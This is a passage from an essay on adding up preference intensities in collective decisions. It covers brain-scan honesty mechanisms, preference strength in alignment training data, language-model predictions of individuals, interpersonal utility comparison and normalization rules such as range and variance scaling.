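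A computer program guessed whether each person placed a low or high value on the good, based on their brain activity while they looked at the screen. The guess did not affect whether the group bought the good, but participants paid a higher tax if it disagreed with their report.

Even an unreliable guess can help, as a simplified calculation shows. If the program is right with probability a, its guess disagrees with a liar's report with probability a and with an honest person's with probability 1 − a. If disagreement costs an extra D, lying raises the expected penalty by (2a − 1)D. At 60% accuracy this is 0.2D, so honesty is the better choice as long as D is more than five times what a lie would otherwise save. At that accuracy, though, honest people also pay the penalty 40% of the time. In the actual experiment, the researchers set the taxes so that honesty was the best policy for everyone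 when accuracy was above 55%, and nobody could expect to lose by taking part when it was above 60%.

| | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy in an earlier experiment with 14 people, which participants heard about | 60% |
| Accuracy that participants later guessed for their own scans | 64% |
| Actual accuracy in the main experiment | 56% |
| Low values that participants falsely reported as high | 3.5% |
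| High values that they truthfully reported as high | 99.5% |
| Share of the possible benefit achieved | 93% |
| Share achievable in theory by the best rule without brain data | 23% |

Participants were almost always honest, but the accuracy of the scans may explain little of this. That accuracy was 56%, with a standard error of 4 percentage points, so it was not clearly better than chance. Participants received no feedback during the experiment, and their belief that the scans worked kept them honest. Krajbich and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on this belief.

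The program also had an easier task than measuring how much someone cares about a real decision, because it only had to distinguish between two levels of payment that the researchers had just shown to the participant. In Caltech's 2009 press release, Antonio Rangel, the senior researcher, imagined scanning a random sample of the people who would benefit from a new highway instead of holding a vote on it. Those scans would replace people's reports, whereas the experiment used scans only to check reports.

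### What alignment training records about strength

Training from human feedback mostly records which of two answers people prefer, not by how much. Halpern and colleagues report that even when people rank several answers, developers often convert the rankings into pairs. When several people judge the same pair, many developers keep only the majority's judgement, so an answer preferred by 51% looks the same as one preferred by everybody. A model fitted to comparisons favours answers many people find acceptable over answers fewer people strongly support.

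Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method can always find the best model from such data, even when it only has to satisfy one person. Suppose one model corrects a dangerous medical error and another improves the style of two other answers. The second model wins two comparisons out of three. Two people could give identical comparisons but want different models, because one thinks the medical error matters far more and the other cares mainly about style.

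They therefore asked five people how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, and collected more than 25,000 judgements. This took roughly 6 to 10% longer than asking only which answer was better. In 401 small tests, in which people could also say which of two models they preferred overall, training on payments favoured the preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for training on comparisons. The two methods disagreed in only 48 tests, where training on payments was right 92% of the time and training on comparisons 33%. But nobody actually had to pay, so exaggerating cost them nothing.

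Some datasets record how strongly people prefer one answer to another. HelpSteer3, for example, uses a scale from −3 to 3. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tests whether stronger ratings from some people predict that another person will prefer the same answer. The results suggest that the ratings contain useful information, but they do not show that the steps between ratings are equal, so a 3 might not mean a preference three times as strong as a 1.

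We can also estimate how strong people's preferences are from how quickly they choose. People tend to choose faster when their preference is stronger, but some people are faster than others in general. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by comparing response times only within groups of similar choices, such as those made by the same person. In simulations, the method predicted choices as well as ordinary training did, with 61 to 83% of the data. It ranks a person's preferences by strength, but it doesn't compare their strength with that of anyone else's.

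### How well language models predict individuals

A direct test would compare a language model's predictions with how strongly each person prefers one collective option to another. Such a test is hard to find in work from 2025 and 2026, although several studies come close.

In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) used data from 267 Brazilians who chose between pairs of policies from the 2022 presidential election. He trained older language models on the choices of half the participants, then used the models to predict the other half's choices from characteristics such as age, education and political views. The four most accurate models predicted about 69 to 77% of the choices correctly. All six models were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives, and for people with a college education than for those without one. The data recorded which policy each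 person preferred, but not how strongly.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of answers, including how willing people were to share an article and how likely they were to apply for a job. They gave a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then asked both the person and the model new questions. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between the people's answers and the model's averaged only 0.20. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match, the average accuracy was 0.75, compared with 0.73 for a model that knew nothing about the person and 0.63 for random answers.

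Average accuracy can therefore be misleading. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about personality questionnaires, where a model can get a low average error by predicting how people in general would answer.

Peng and colleagues also found that the models' answers varied less than people's. This error would be especially harmful when adding up intensities, because people who care unusually strongly would look closer to average. In the running example, the average intensity is 1.8. If the estimates kept only a quarter of each person's distance from that average, the sixty would be estimated at 1.6 and the forty at 2.1. A would then win 96 to 84, although the true totals are 60 to 120.

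Two other studies look more directly at strength. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), older language models rated how much better one answer was than another. Their ratings correlated with human ratings at about 0.4, and at about 0.25 on the 60% of examples where people disagreed most. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026) tests how well newer models, including GPT-5, predict both the exact rating each person gave a message and the rating's direction. People rated messages the models selected for them higher than randomly selected ones. This suggests that models can predict something useful about individuals' ratings, but finding a message effective is different from wanting a policy.

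Kaufmann and colleagues propose a measure that isolates strength of preference. It is the correlation, across many pairs of options, between the true and predicted sizes of the gap between the two options, ignoring which one is better. A score of 0 means that the model has learned nothing about strength, and 1 means that it has learned it perfectly. But real datasets rarely contain the true gaps. We can infer little from the weak results so far about what a superintelligence could do, but people would still need an independent measure of strength to check its estimates. The obvious candidate is choices between gambles, which have the flaws described above.

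### Whether people would still need to vote

Brighouse and Fleurbaey consider the objection that if officials could measure stakes precisely enough to weight votes, they would already know the best decision, so nobody would need to vote. They reply that stakes show how strongly a decision affects people's interests but not in which direction. Officials may know that a reservoir would greatly affect everyone in a valley without knowing who would rather take compensation and leave.

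This reply works well when officials know people's stakes only roughly, but not for a superintelligence that can estimate preferences accurately. Nora's scores of 80 for the street and 0 for the car park show which she prefers and by how much. If a superintelligence had such scores for everyone, on a scale that allowed it to add them, ballots would give it no new information about existing preferences.

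Brighouse and Fleurbaey have another reason for voting, which would still apply if the estimates were accurate. They think people should represent themselves whenever they can, and that only those who can't, such as young children, should have trustees. A superintelligence that acted on its estimates would in effect be a trustee for every competent adult.

Voting also provides a kind of consent. A surgeon who correctly predicts that a patient would agree to an operation must still ask her, because predicting her agreement doesn't give the surgeon permission. Acting on estimates alone is likewise not deference in the sense used here, because people have not chosen anything. But people who vote against the winning option haven't consented to it, and in the running example there are at least forty of them whichever option wins. At most, they have agreed to the procedure. People could agree to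 estimation in the same way, by voting to adopt it and voting again every few years on whether to keep it.

A vote can also reveal some errors. Suppose a superintelligence recorded in advance how 1,000 randomly chosen people would vote and claimed to be right 95% of the time. About 950 of its predictions should be correct, give or take 14. If only 900 were correct, people would know something was wrong.

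However, an ordinary vote doesn't show whether estimates of intensity are right. If the forty had intensity 1.4 instead of the estimated 3, A would have the larger total, 60 to 56, but the forty would still vote for B. Asking a random sample of people to spend voice credits on real decisions would provide some evidence, though only about how much each person cares about one issue compared with another.

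The prospect of a vote also gives people a reason to learn more and to change their minds. The man who favours the factory might find out about his well. A superintelligence could try to predict where discussions before a vote would lead, but people who form preferences only when asked might reach different conclusions depending on who spoke first. By choosing which discussion to predict, the superintelligence would partly choose the result. A real vote leaves more of that choice to the people, although whoever words the question still has some influence.

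If preferences are settled and the estimates are accurate, a vote can't improve the total. If an equal vote could overrule the estimates, the sixty could defeat the forty again. If the vote had no power, it would be only ceremonial, and people would have little reason to think carefully before taking part.

As a compromise, the superintelligence could estimate only the weights and let people choose between A and B themselves. Each of the sixty would then have weight 1, and each of the forty weight 3. If 11 of the forty unexpectedly voted for A, A would win 93 to 87. But a person whose vote surprises the superintelligence may also care more or less than it thought. If those 11 turned out to prefer A with an intensity of only 1, the correct totals would be 71 for A and 87 for B. The superintelligence would therefore have to revise people's weights after seeing how they voted.

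## Whether one person's intensity can be compared with another's

A superintelligence might predict every choice Leila would ever make and still not know whether she cares more than her neighbour Tom. Each person's choices put their preferences on a separate scale. Adding Leila's preferences to Tom's requires an interpersonal comparison, a judgement about whether one person's gain is larger than another's loss.

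### One exchange rate between two people

Suppose the council may close Leila and Tom's street to cars. Leila wants it closed and Tom wants it open.

| | Street closed | Street open |
|---|---|---|
| Leila | 5 | 1 |
| Tom | 2 | 8 |
| Sum | 7 | 9 |
| Leila, multiplied by ten | 50 | 10 |
| New sum, with Tom unchanged | 52 | 18 |

The open street wins by 9 to 7, but if we multiply Leila's numbers by ten, the closed street wins by 52 to 18. Leila would make the same choices in both cases, because the unit of her scale is arbitrary.

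Adding 100 to each of Leila's numbers would raise both sums equally, so only the size of her unit matters, not where her scale starts. Closing the street raises Leila's score by 4 of her units and lowers Tom's by 6 of his. If one of her units is worth k of his, closing the street has the larger total when 4k > 6, or k > 1.5. But their choices between gambles are compatible with every positive value of k. A group of n people needs n − 1 exchange rates like this one.

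A rough comparison is sometimes enough. In the running example, where the totals are 120 for B and 60 for A, B should win as long as a B supporter's unit is worth more than half an A supporter's. Most people would agree that falling into acid is worse for one person than an ant bite is for another. People make such judgements easily, and Narens and Luce (1983) observe that two people increasingly agree about whose preference is stronger as they get to know each other. But Narens and Luce argue that this agreement probably doesn't show that people's utilities are really comparable.

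The economist Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, distinguishes between comparing gains in utility and comparing levels of utility. Someone deciding which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket is comparing gains. Someone who wants to help whoever is worst off needs to compare levels. Adding up intensities only requires comparing gains.

If we could compare levels, we could also work out the exchange rate, provided each person's utilities are cardinal. Suppose Leila is as well off at 2 on her scale as Tom is at 10 on his, and as well off at 6 as he is at 30. Then 4 of her units equal 20 of his, so k is 5. We could match two thermometers with different markings in the same way, by dipping both in freezing and boiling water. But it is hard to find two points at which we know Leila and Tom are equally well off.

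### Why more data about choices would not help

A superintelligence would arguably still face this problem. Utility numbers only represent preferences, and preferences don't fix a common unit for different people, so more data about preferences can't supply one.

The claim that people's intensities lack a common unit is a mathematical result. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, imagines far more evidence than anyone could collect, including each person's choice between every pair of gambles. Even then, we could change one person's unit without changing anyone else's, and the evidence would fit equally well.

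Choices that affect other people show only the rate at which the chooser is willing to trade. Leila might give up one of her own units to spare Tom two of his, but Tom may trade at a different rate. People's opinions about such comparisons are also difficult to combine. Ng (1997), in *A Case for Happiness, Cardinalism, and Interpersonal Comparability*, discusses a result by the economist Kevin Roberts, who found that these opinions are not themselves comparable. Even with rich information, the only way to combine them that met Roberts's conditions was to follow one person's opinion.

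A superintelligence could observe people's faces, heartbeats and brains as well as their choices. List supposes that some observable signal reliably grows with the size of each person's gain. It might read 20 when Leila hears that the street will close, and also 20 when Tom hears that it will stay open. These readings are compatible with Leila and Tom caring equally, but also with Leila caring ten times as much, if a feeling of the same strength produces a tenth as much signal in her as in Tom. Concluding that they care equally requires assuming that the signal and utility are related in the same way in everybody.

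List describes three attitudes to the assumption that people who are alike in every observable way also have the same utility. Realists think it is literally true, perhaps because utility is a physical state. Others accept it as good scientific practice. Harsanyi argued in 1955 that a hidden difference between such people is "a completely gratuitous hypothesis". Sceptics reply that there is no scientific reason to assume sameness either.

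Harsanyi's defence is persuasive for two people who are alike in every relevant way. It is weaker for Leila and Tom, because their brains and histories differ in many ways, any of which might affect how strongly a feeling shows up in the signal.

The claim that utility only represents preferences is easier to reject. Many modern economists define utility that way, but someone comparing how happy people feel means something else by the word. The argument therefore shows that preferences alone can't supply exchange rates, but it leaves open whether felt experience could.

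Refusing to compare people at all also creates a problem. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for ranking three or more options can meet four modest conditions together. Such a rule would have to work whatever people prefer, follow unanimous preferences, rank any two options using only people's preferences between those two, and give nobody the power to decide everything. List notes that the conflict remains if we replace people's rankings with the more informative numbers derived from their choices between gambles, as long as those numbers aren't comparable between people. It disappears if we can compare either people's gains or their levels.

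In *Individual and Social Welfare*, Pearce (2021) blames economists' attitude to Arrow's theorem on logical positivism, which tied the meaning of a claim to whether observation could test it. He thinks positivism led Arrow to impose the condition about pairs of options, and he considers that condition an unfortunate idea. Dropping it is another way to avoid the theorem's conclusion, but adding utilities would still require exchange rates between different people's utilities.

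### Robbins: facts or value judgements

Economists' doubts about comparison owe much to Lionel Robbins. In a 1932 passage that List quotes, Robbins argued that introspection doesn't let one person measure what goes on in another's mind. He concluded, "There is no way of comparing the satisfactions of two different people."

William Stanley Jevons wrote that one mind might be a thousand times as sensitive as another, but that nobody could ever discover the difference if it were in the same proportion for everything.

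Robbins was less opposed to comparing people's utility than his reputation suggests. He allowed people to assume that everyone has an equal capacity for satisfaction, but he considered this an ethical assumption, not a scientific finding. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a 1938 comment (reprinted as Robbins 1997), he described the practical implications of the dispute as "very slender". Even Mises Wire, a website that publishes arguments for banning interpersonal comparisons from welfare economics, acknowledges that the comment does not dismiss them as meaningless.

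In *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, the economist Murray Rothbard objected that even an ethical assumption must have a meaning, and that "equal" has none if satisfaction has no unit. This is a fair objection to the claim that people actually have equal capacities for satisfaction. A policy of treating people as if their capacities were equal could avoid the objection, but only by specifying which changes in their lives count as equal. For example, the policy might treat an hour of severe pain as equally bad for everyone.

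Ng regards comparisons between people as subjective judgements of fact, not value judgements, because a comparison alone doesn't settle what we should do. If Leila would gain more from closing the street than Tom would lose, and we want the largest total, then the street should close. Someone who wanted the smallest total would draw the opposite conclusion from the same comparison.

Ng is right that a comparison doesn't by itself recommend anything. But if no observation could favour one exchange rate over another, people would have to choose one for other reasons, probably including fairness. Even if a superintelligence recorded every reaction Leila and Tom have, on Robbins's view it would still need an ethical assumption, such as equal capacity, to compare their intensities.

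### Imagining being someone else

According to Harsanyi, we compare how strongly people feel by imagining ourselves in their place. To judge what a closed street would mean to Leila, Tom must imagine living there with her tastes and history instead of his own. Harsanyi writes a person's utility as V(A, R), where A is the person's situation, R lists the psychological characteristics that explain why people's tastes differ, and V represents the psychological laws that determine utility from A and R. V is the same for everyone because R includes every relevant difference between people.

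Harsanyi admits that we know very little about V and that we will make mistakes, especially about people whose backgrounds are very different from ours. But he points out that a mistaken comparison can still be meaningful.

A superintelligence could presumably learn far more about human psychology and make fewer mistakes, but predicting everyone's choices would not single out one V. Let c(R) be any positive number that depends on a person's characteristics. Then c(R) × V(A, R) predicts the same choices as V(A, R), because it multiplies each person's numbers by a constant. The street should close if c is 1 for someone like Tom and 10 for someone like Leila, but it should stay open if c is 1 for both.

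The philosopher Daniel Hausman made a related objection in 1995. Psychological laws might explain how people come to have their preferences, but comparing the strength of different people's preferences would need different laws, which link each person's preferences to some impersonal measure. Hausman sees no evidence for any such laws.

We could instead ask an observer which life she would rather risk having. Suppose that, in Harsanyi's thought experiment, known as the original position, she has a probability p of becoming Leila, with Leila's tastes, and 1 − p of becoming Tom, with his. Closing the street brings her an expected gain of 4kp and an expected loss of 6(1 − p), both in Tom's units. If she is indifferent to the closure when p is 0.6, her exchange rate k is 1. An observer who is indifferent when p is 0.4 has a k of 2.25. The street should stay open under the first observer's exchange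 rate but close under the second's.

In *Extending the Original Position*, Hammond (2013) shows how a thought experiment of this kind can produce a unique rule for combining people's utilities. The observer also chooses the probability of becoming each person, and the resulting rule includes comparisons of both utility gains and utility levels between people. A superintelligence could predict how any observer would choose between these gambles, but it would still have to assume that one observer's choices should count for everyone, or that all suitable observers would agree.

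### What Harsanyi's theorem leaves open

Harsanyi also gave an argument for adding utilities that does not start by comparing people. His theorem, from 1955, concerns a social planner or moral observer who ranks prospects, meaning options whose outcomes may be uncertain. Mongin (1994) states its two conditions. Each person's utilities, and the planner's, must come from consistent choices between gambles. If everyone is indifferent between two prospects, the planner must be indifferent too. It follows that the planner's utility has the form

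u = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b,

where u₁ is the first person's utility, a₁ is its weight and b is a constant.

In outline, the proof is as follows. If two prospects give each person the same utility, the planner is indifferent between them, so the planner's utility depends only on the list of individual utilities. A coin toss between any two prospects gives each person the average of their utilities from the two, and the same is true for the planner. So the planner's utility for the average of two lists must be the average of the planner's utilities for each list. A weighted sum plus a constant has this property, and curved functions don't.

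*Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* uses a stronger condition, under which a prospect is better overall if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else. This condition makes everyone's weight positive.

But neither version determines how large the weights should be. If Leila and Tom both have weight 1, the open street wins by 9 to 7, but if Leila's weight rises to 2, the closed street wins by 12 to 10. A planner using either set of weights satisfies all the conditions. Requiring equal weights has no definite meaning until someone chooses the units for each person's utility, because multiplying Leila's utilities by ten and dividing her weight by ten leaves every decision unchanged.

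The theorem does show that a planner who meets its conditions must use exchange rates. If a superintelligence always respected unanimous preferences and was consistent about risk, its decisions would imply particular weights, even if nobody had written them down.

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, held that the weights have an objective basis if we know enough about people's individual characteristics, and that with little information they partly reflect value judgements. The multiplier c(R) makes it harder to infer from this that a superintelligence with complete information could find the right weights. Two people with identical characteristics have the same c, so comparing them is easy, but when their characteristics differ, as Leila's and Tom's do, someone has to assume how those differences affect the strength of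 their feelings.

Another objection, made by John Roemer among others, is that the theorem adds up utilities inferred from choices between gambles, which are unrelated to the comparable amounts of well-being that a social total needs. Ng (1999) argues that they are the same thing, apart from an arbitrary zero point. In his view, people are cautious about gambling with money because each extra dollar adds less to their well-being than the last. But these utilities and well-being would differ for anyone who also dislikes risk for its own sake.

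### Hausman on comparing satisfied preferences

Hausman examined the view that a person's well-being consists in having her preferences satisfied. On this view, a preference is satisfied when the world is as she wants it, whatever she feels about it. Comparing Leila's well-being with Tom's then means asking whose preferences are satisfied to a greater extent.

If we only know how two people rank their options, we can rarely tell whose preference is stronger. Suppose keeping the street as it is comes third among five options Leila has thought of and fourth among ten that Tom has thought of. Counting the options below it doesn't settle who ranks it higher, because the count depends on how we divide them up. "Plant trees" could be one option or two, "plant oaks" and "plant limes". Once we include gambles, infinitely many options lie above and below any option in the middle. Hausman concludes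 that we can compare only three positions in a ranking: the top, the bottom and everything in between.

Numbers from gambles help compare people's intensity only if each person's scale has a top and a bottom. If every scale does, Hausman thinks the only correct comparison sets everyone's bottom at 0 and top at 1. Each scale covers everything the person has conceived of, not just the options on the ballot. If Leila's and Tom's scales are each 200 of their own units long, closing the street moves her up by 4/200, or 0.02, and him down by 6/200, or 0.03, so the street should stay open.

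Hausman argues for this rule without appealing to fairness. At the very bottom, he says, none of a person's preferences are satisfied, so no one there can have more satisfaction than anyone else. Anyone who says that Leila's bottom is worse than Tom's must be thinking of something other than satisfied preferences, such as suffering.

Under this rule, if Leila began to imagine far better cities and her scale grew to 400 units, her gain from closing the street would fall to 0.01, though she would enjoy the quiet just as much. Hausman takes odd results like this as a reason to give up the view that well-being is the satisfaction of preferences.

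In a reply also titled *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Weintraub argues that Hausman's case for the rule fails. She also questions his premise that a theory of well-being is untenable if it doesn't allow ethically acceptable comparisons, arguing that this premise would undermine other plausible theories as well.

Hausman's conclusion matters more for stakes than for intensities. People who want collective choices to follow their wishes could still compare preferences without believing that satisfying preferences is what makes a life go well. A superintelligence could then map each person's preferences in detail and check whether her preference scale has a top and a bottom. But many people's scales may not have both, and even if they do, the superintelligence would have to assume that the distance from bottom to top counts equally for everyone.

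### Felt experience and noticeable differences

Many hedonists, who hold that happiness is what ultimately matters, think that feelings have real magnitudes. Ng agrees, and regards net happiness (enjoyment minus suffering) as what people ultimately value. On this view, zero has a natural meaning because it is the point at which someone is neither enjoying herself nor suffering. Ng admits that people often can't tell which of two experiences was better. But people may also be unable to tell which of two differently shaped containers holds more water, even though volume is a real quantity.

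Ng also argues that the belief that minds can't be compared relies on the idea of a soul. He thinks that if minds are biological, their states must be comparable, at least in principle. His argument makes it reasonable to expect that the strength of a feeling has some physical basis, but we still wouldn't know which physical quantity to measure, or whether equal amounts of it feel equally strong to different people.

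His own proposal avoids that question by counting pleasure in units of the smallest increase a person can perceive. Taste has similar thresholds. Nobody can taste the difference between 2 spoons of sugar in a coffee and 1.9999. Someone might not notice a change from 2 to 1.95, or from 1.95 to 1.9, but might still prefer 2 to 1.9. If closing the street would raise Leila's happiness by 12 of these units and lower Tom's by 8, the total would rise by 4.

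The economist Francis Edgeworth proposed in 1881 that these steps are equal for everybody, and called this "a first principle incapable of proof". Ng derives it from other axioms. Under the most important one, society is better off if half of the people notice an improvement and the other half notice no change.

For example, four people might face two changes, each of which would raise two people's happiness by one barely noticeable step and lower the other two's by one step.

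| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First change | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Second change | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Both changes | +2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

If the gains were slightly above the threshold and the losses slightly below it, each change would be an improvement under the axiom. If the losses were slightly above it and the gains slightly below, each change would make things worse. So if social welfare varies smoothly, each change leaves it the same when the gains and losses are exactly at the threshold. Together, the two changes take two steps from Person 4 and give two to Person 1 without changing social welfare. The argument works for any pair of people, so everyone's steps must count equally.

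The axiom already includes the comparison it is meant to support. Suppose Leila can distinguish forty levels of feeling between misery and delight, while Tom can distinguish only ten. Under the axiom, moving from misery to delight counts four times as much for her as for him. This might be correct if she really feels more. But if she is only better at telling feelings apart, Tom's unnoticed losses could be larger than her noticed gains, and applying the axiom would wrongly leave them out.

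A superintelligence could measure people's thresholds much more precisely than a questionnaire can. It could also record how long feelings last, which Ng says the method must account for. It would still have to assume that a noticeable step is worth the same to everyone, and at every point between agony and delight. People who care about things other than happiness would have to accept that those things don't count.

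### The utility monster

The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" who gains so much more from other people's sacrifices than they lose that maximizing total utility means giving him everything. Someone far less extreme could decide a vote that adds up intensities. In the running example, B leads 120 to 60, but A would win if one A supporter's intensity were above 61 instead of 1.

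Diminishing returns don't remove the problem. Suppose happiness grows with the square root of a person's resources, and one man gets ten times as much happiness as anyone else from the same amount. Total happiness is greatest when he has 100 times the resources of each other person, so if there are 100 others, he has as much as all of them put together.

Hausman argues that a utility monster, someone who gains more than other people lose, can't exist if we only know how people rank their options. Rankings don't measure the size of gains, even within one person's life, so it makes no sense to claim that someone always gains more. If everyone's preferences are instead measured on a scale from 0 to 1, gains have sizes, but moving from the bottom to the top is the same gain for everyone. A person can still have an unusually large share of her scale at stake in one decision.

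Other utility monsters are only hypotheses. List considers two people who behave identically in every observable way, and supposes that one is a thousand times as sensitive to pleasure and pain. This fits all the evidence, but so does the hypothesis that the other person is the more sensitive one, so a superintelligence would have no reason to favour either of them.

The threat is real if feelings have comparable magnitudes, people's capacities for them differ greatly, and the rule adds up the feelings without a limit. Ng mentions two ways of increasing those capacities. Genetic engineering might one day raise people's capacity for happiness. Stimulating the brain's pleasure centres can already cause intense pleasure, which Ng says doesn't diminish with repetition because the stimulation bypasses the nerves that normally dull it.

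If a superintelligence could create people with a far greater capacity for happiness than ours, accurate measurement would make such a "utility monster" more dangerous, because it would confirm the monster's claim to nearly everything. Capping each person's weight would prevent this, but it would mean giving up the idea that equal amounts of happiness always count equally.

### A hidden fact, a chosen theory or no fact

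Rossi points out in *Two Platitudes About Interpersonal Comparisons* that we have to decide what we are comparing before we can ask whether the comparison is possible. Disagreements about what a superintelligence could do often depend on what is being compared, because people who doubt that comparisons are possible may have different problems in mind.

There may be a fact about who cares more that we can't observe yet. Harsanyi describes people who claim to get great enjoyment from a very obscure kind of abstract art. He can't tell whether they really enjoy it or are deceiving themselves. If enjoyment shows up in the brain reliably and in the same way for everyone, a superintelligence could measure it and settle the comparison. Better instruments would not help with Jevons's hidden difference in sensitivity, which by definition leaves no trace.

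Another view is that there is a fact about how two people's intensities compare only once we have chosen a theory of well-being. The examples of Leila and Tom give different results under the two theories discussed above.

| What counts | Leila's gain from closing the street | Tom's loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness, in noticeable steps | 12 | 8 | Close it |
| Satisfied preferences, as a share of each person's full scale | 0.02 | 0.03 | Keep it open |

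Even if a superintelligence measured all four numbers perfectly, people would still have to decide which row matters. Better measurement helps a great deal once they have chosen a theory and accepted its assumption about what counts equally for different people.

The third diagnosis is that there is no fact about whose intensity is greater. List separates this from the weaker claim that the evidence fits several answers, one of which might still be true. If none is true, measurement can't settle the comparison.

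Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, seems to have had a similar worry about adding up happiness. In a remark quoted at the start of Binmore (2009), *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, he wrote that "you might as well pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears." But a shopkeeper can add apples to pears by weight, price or number. Her choice of measure depends on what she needs the total for, because the properties of the fruit don't determine which one to use.

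List makes a similar point with an example about translation from the philosopher W. V. Quine. A speaker of an unknown language says "Gavagai!" whenever a rabbit appears. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and Quine thought no evidence about the speaker's behaviour could decide between them. People translate anyway, relying on simplicity and convention. List thinks we can compare different people's utilities in the same way, even if there is no underlying fact.

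One way to do this is to declare that a particular change matters equally to everyone. Suppose people choose the move from severe hunger to having enough food. If that is worth 40 of Leila's units and 100 of Tom's, k is 2.5 and the street should close. If they choose the move from loneliness to company, and it is worth 60 units to each, k is 1 and the street should stay open. They could also treat each person's full range of utilities as equal, or how much those utilities vary. More accurate measurements of Leila and Tom would not show which of these to choose.

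## Choosing a common scale for adding preferences

The council must decide about the cars on Leila and Tom's street even if nobody can tell which of the two cares more. It could adopt an exchange rate because the rate seems fair, much as countries give every adult one vote without claiming that every adult has the same interest in the result. A normalization is a rule for putting different people's utility numbers on one scale so that they can be added.

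MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, describe three reasons for adopting a common scale, only the first of which requires the scale to be accurate. Someone who sets everybody's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1 might believe that these outcomes really are equally bad and equally good for everyone. She might instead believe that some people's preferences span a wider range, but think it unfair to let a utility monster dominate decisions for that reason. Or she might think there is no fact about how different people's preferences compare, and want a scale that people can accept as a basis for agreement.

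Most of their article is about a similar problem, in which one person is unsure which of several moral theories is right and each theory has its own units. They mention the objection that fairness is owed to people, not to theories. That objection doesn't apply when the scale compares people's preferences, so their argument from fairness is stronger for voters than for theories.

### Equal ranges

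Range normalization, the scale from 0 to 1 that Hausman discussed, replaces a person's utility u(x) for option x with

(u(x) − worst) / (best − worst),

where "worst" and "best" are her lowest and highest utilities. If the scale covers only the options on the ballot and there are just two of them, everybody has one option at 1 and the other at 0. Adding the numbers is then the same as counting heads, and A wins the running example by 60 to 40.

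For intensity to count, the scale therefore has to cover more than the options on the ballot. Suppose it covers everything the superintelligence might ever do, and the distance from worst to best is 10 units for each of the 100 people. Dividing by that distance makes the choice between A and B worth 0.1 to each of the sixty who prefer A and 0.3 to each of the forty who prefer B, so B wins by 12 to 6. If the distance were 30 units for the forty, the choice would be worth only 0.1 to each of them too, and A would win by 6 to 4.

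MacAskill and colleagues call a scale narrow if it uses only the options in the current decision, and broad if it uses all the decisions that could arise. They prove that narrow scales of this kind lead to cycles. Ines, Joel and Kim, who were choosing between a road, a clinic and a pool, would end up in a cycle again if each pair of options had its own range, because every comparison would be an ordinary majority vote. Broad scales also let a decision matter more to one person than to another. But people rarely know where an option lies among everything possible, though a superintelligence might be able to estimate this.

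### Ann, Ben and four options

Two people's utilities can have equal ranges but be spread differently between the extremes. For example, Ann wants X and is nearly indifferent among the other options, while Ben likes Y and Z equally and dislikes X and W equally.

| | X | Y | Z | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum with equal ranges | 1 | 1.05 | 1 | 0 |
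| Sum after dividing by each person's standard deviation | 2.35 | 2.12 | 2 | 0 |

With equal ranges, Y wins because it gives Ben everything he wants and Ann a little.

Variance normalization divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation, a measure of how far they typically lie from their average. If there are n options with equal weight and the person's average utility is m, the standard deviation is

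σ = √( ((u(x₁) − m)² + … + (u(xₙ) − m)²) / n ).

Ann's average is 0.2625 and her standard deviation is about 0.43. Ben's are both 0.5. Dividing by the standard deviations raises Ann's 1 to 2.35 but Ben's only to 2, so X wins.

Ben's standard deviation is as large as it can be on a scale from 0 to 1, because half of his utilities are at each end. Most of Ann's utilities are near 0, so her standard deviation is smaller, and dividing by a smaller number gives her more weight. The effect grows with the number of options. The table below compares someone who wants only one option, and is indifferent between the rest, with someone who likes half of the options.

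| Number of options | Standard deviation of the person who wants one | Her weight compared with that of the person who likes half |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.43 | 1.15 times |
| 10 | 0.30 | 1.7 times |
| 100 | 0.10 | 5 times |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 50 times |

A hundred options make 4,950 pairs. Someone who wants a single option cares about the result in only 99 of those pairs, while someone who likes half the options cares in 2,500. Variance normalization compensates by giving the first person more weight in the few comparisons that matter to her. Someone who dreads one option and is indifferent among the rest gets the same extra weight against it.

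This rule may not always be fair, because it favours fussy people over flexible ones. A man who will accept only one of a hundred designs for the town square has five times the weight of a neighbour who would be happy with fifty of them, though this may do her little harm because she is easier to please.

### The case for variance

MacAskill and colleagues judge scales by their "principle of equal say", under which people or theories with an equal claim should have equal influence.

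While arguing that the choice of scale is arbitrary, the economist Amartya Sen suggested a method that amounts to equalizing the gap between each person's average and worst outcomes. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli made a similar point using the gap between the average and the best. Suppose Cara loves one option out of four, giving her utilities of 1, 0, 0 and 0, while Dev hates one and has utilities of 1, 1, 1 and 0. Their preferences are mirror images, so neither seems entitled to more say. But the gap between best and average is 0.75 for Cara and 0.25 for Dev, so equalizing these gaps would give Dev three times Cara's weight. Equalizing the gaps between average and worst would instead give Cara three times Dev's weight. Equalizing either the range or the variance of their utilities would give them equal weight.

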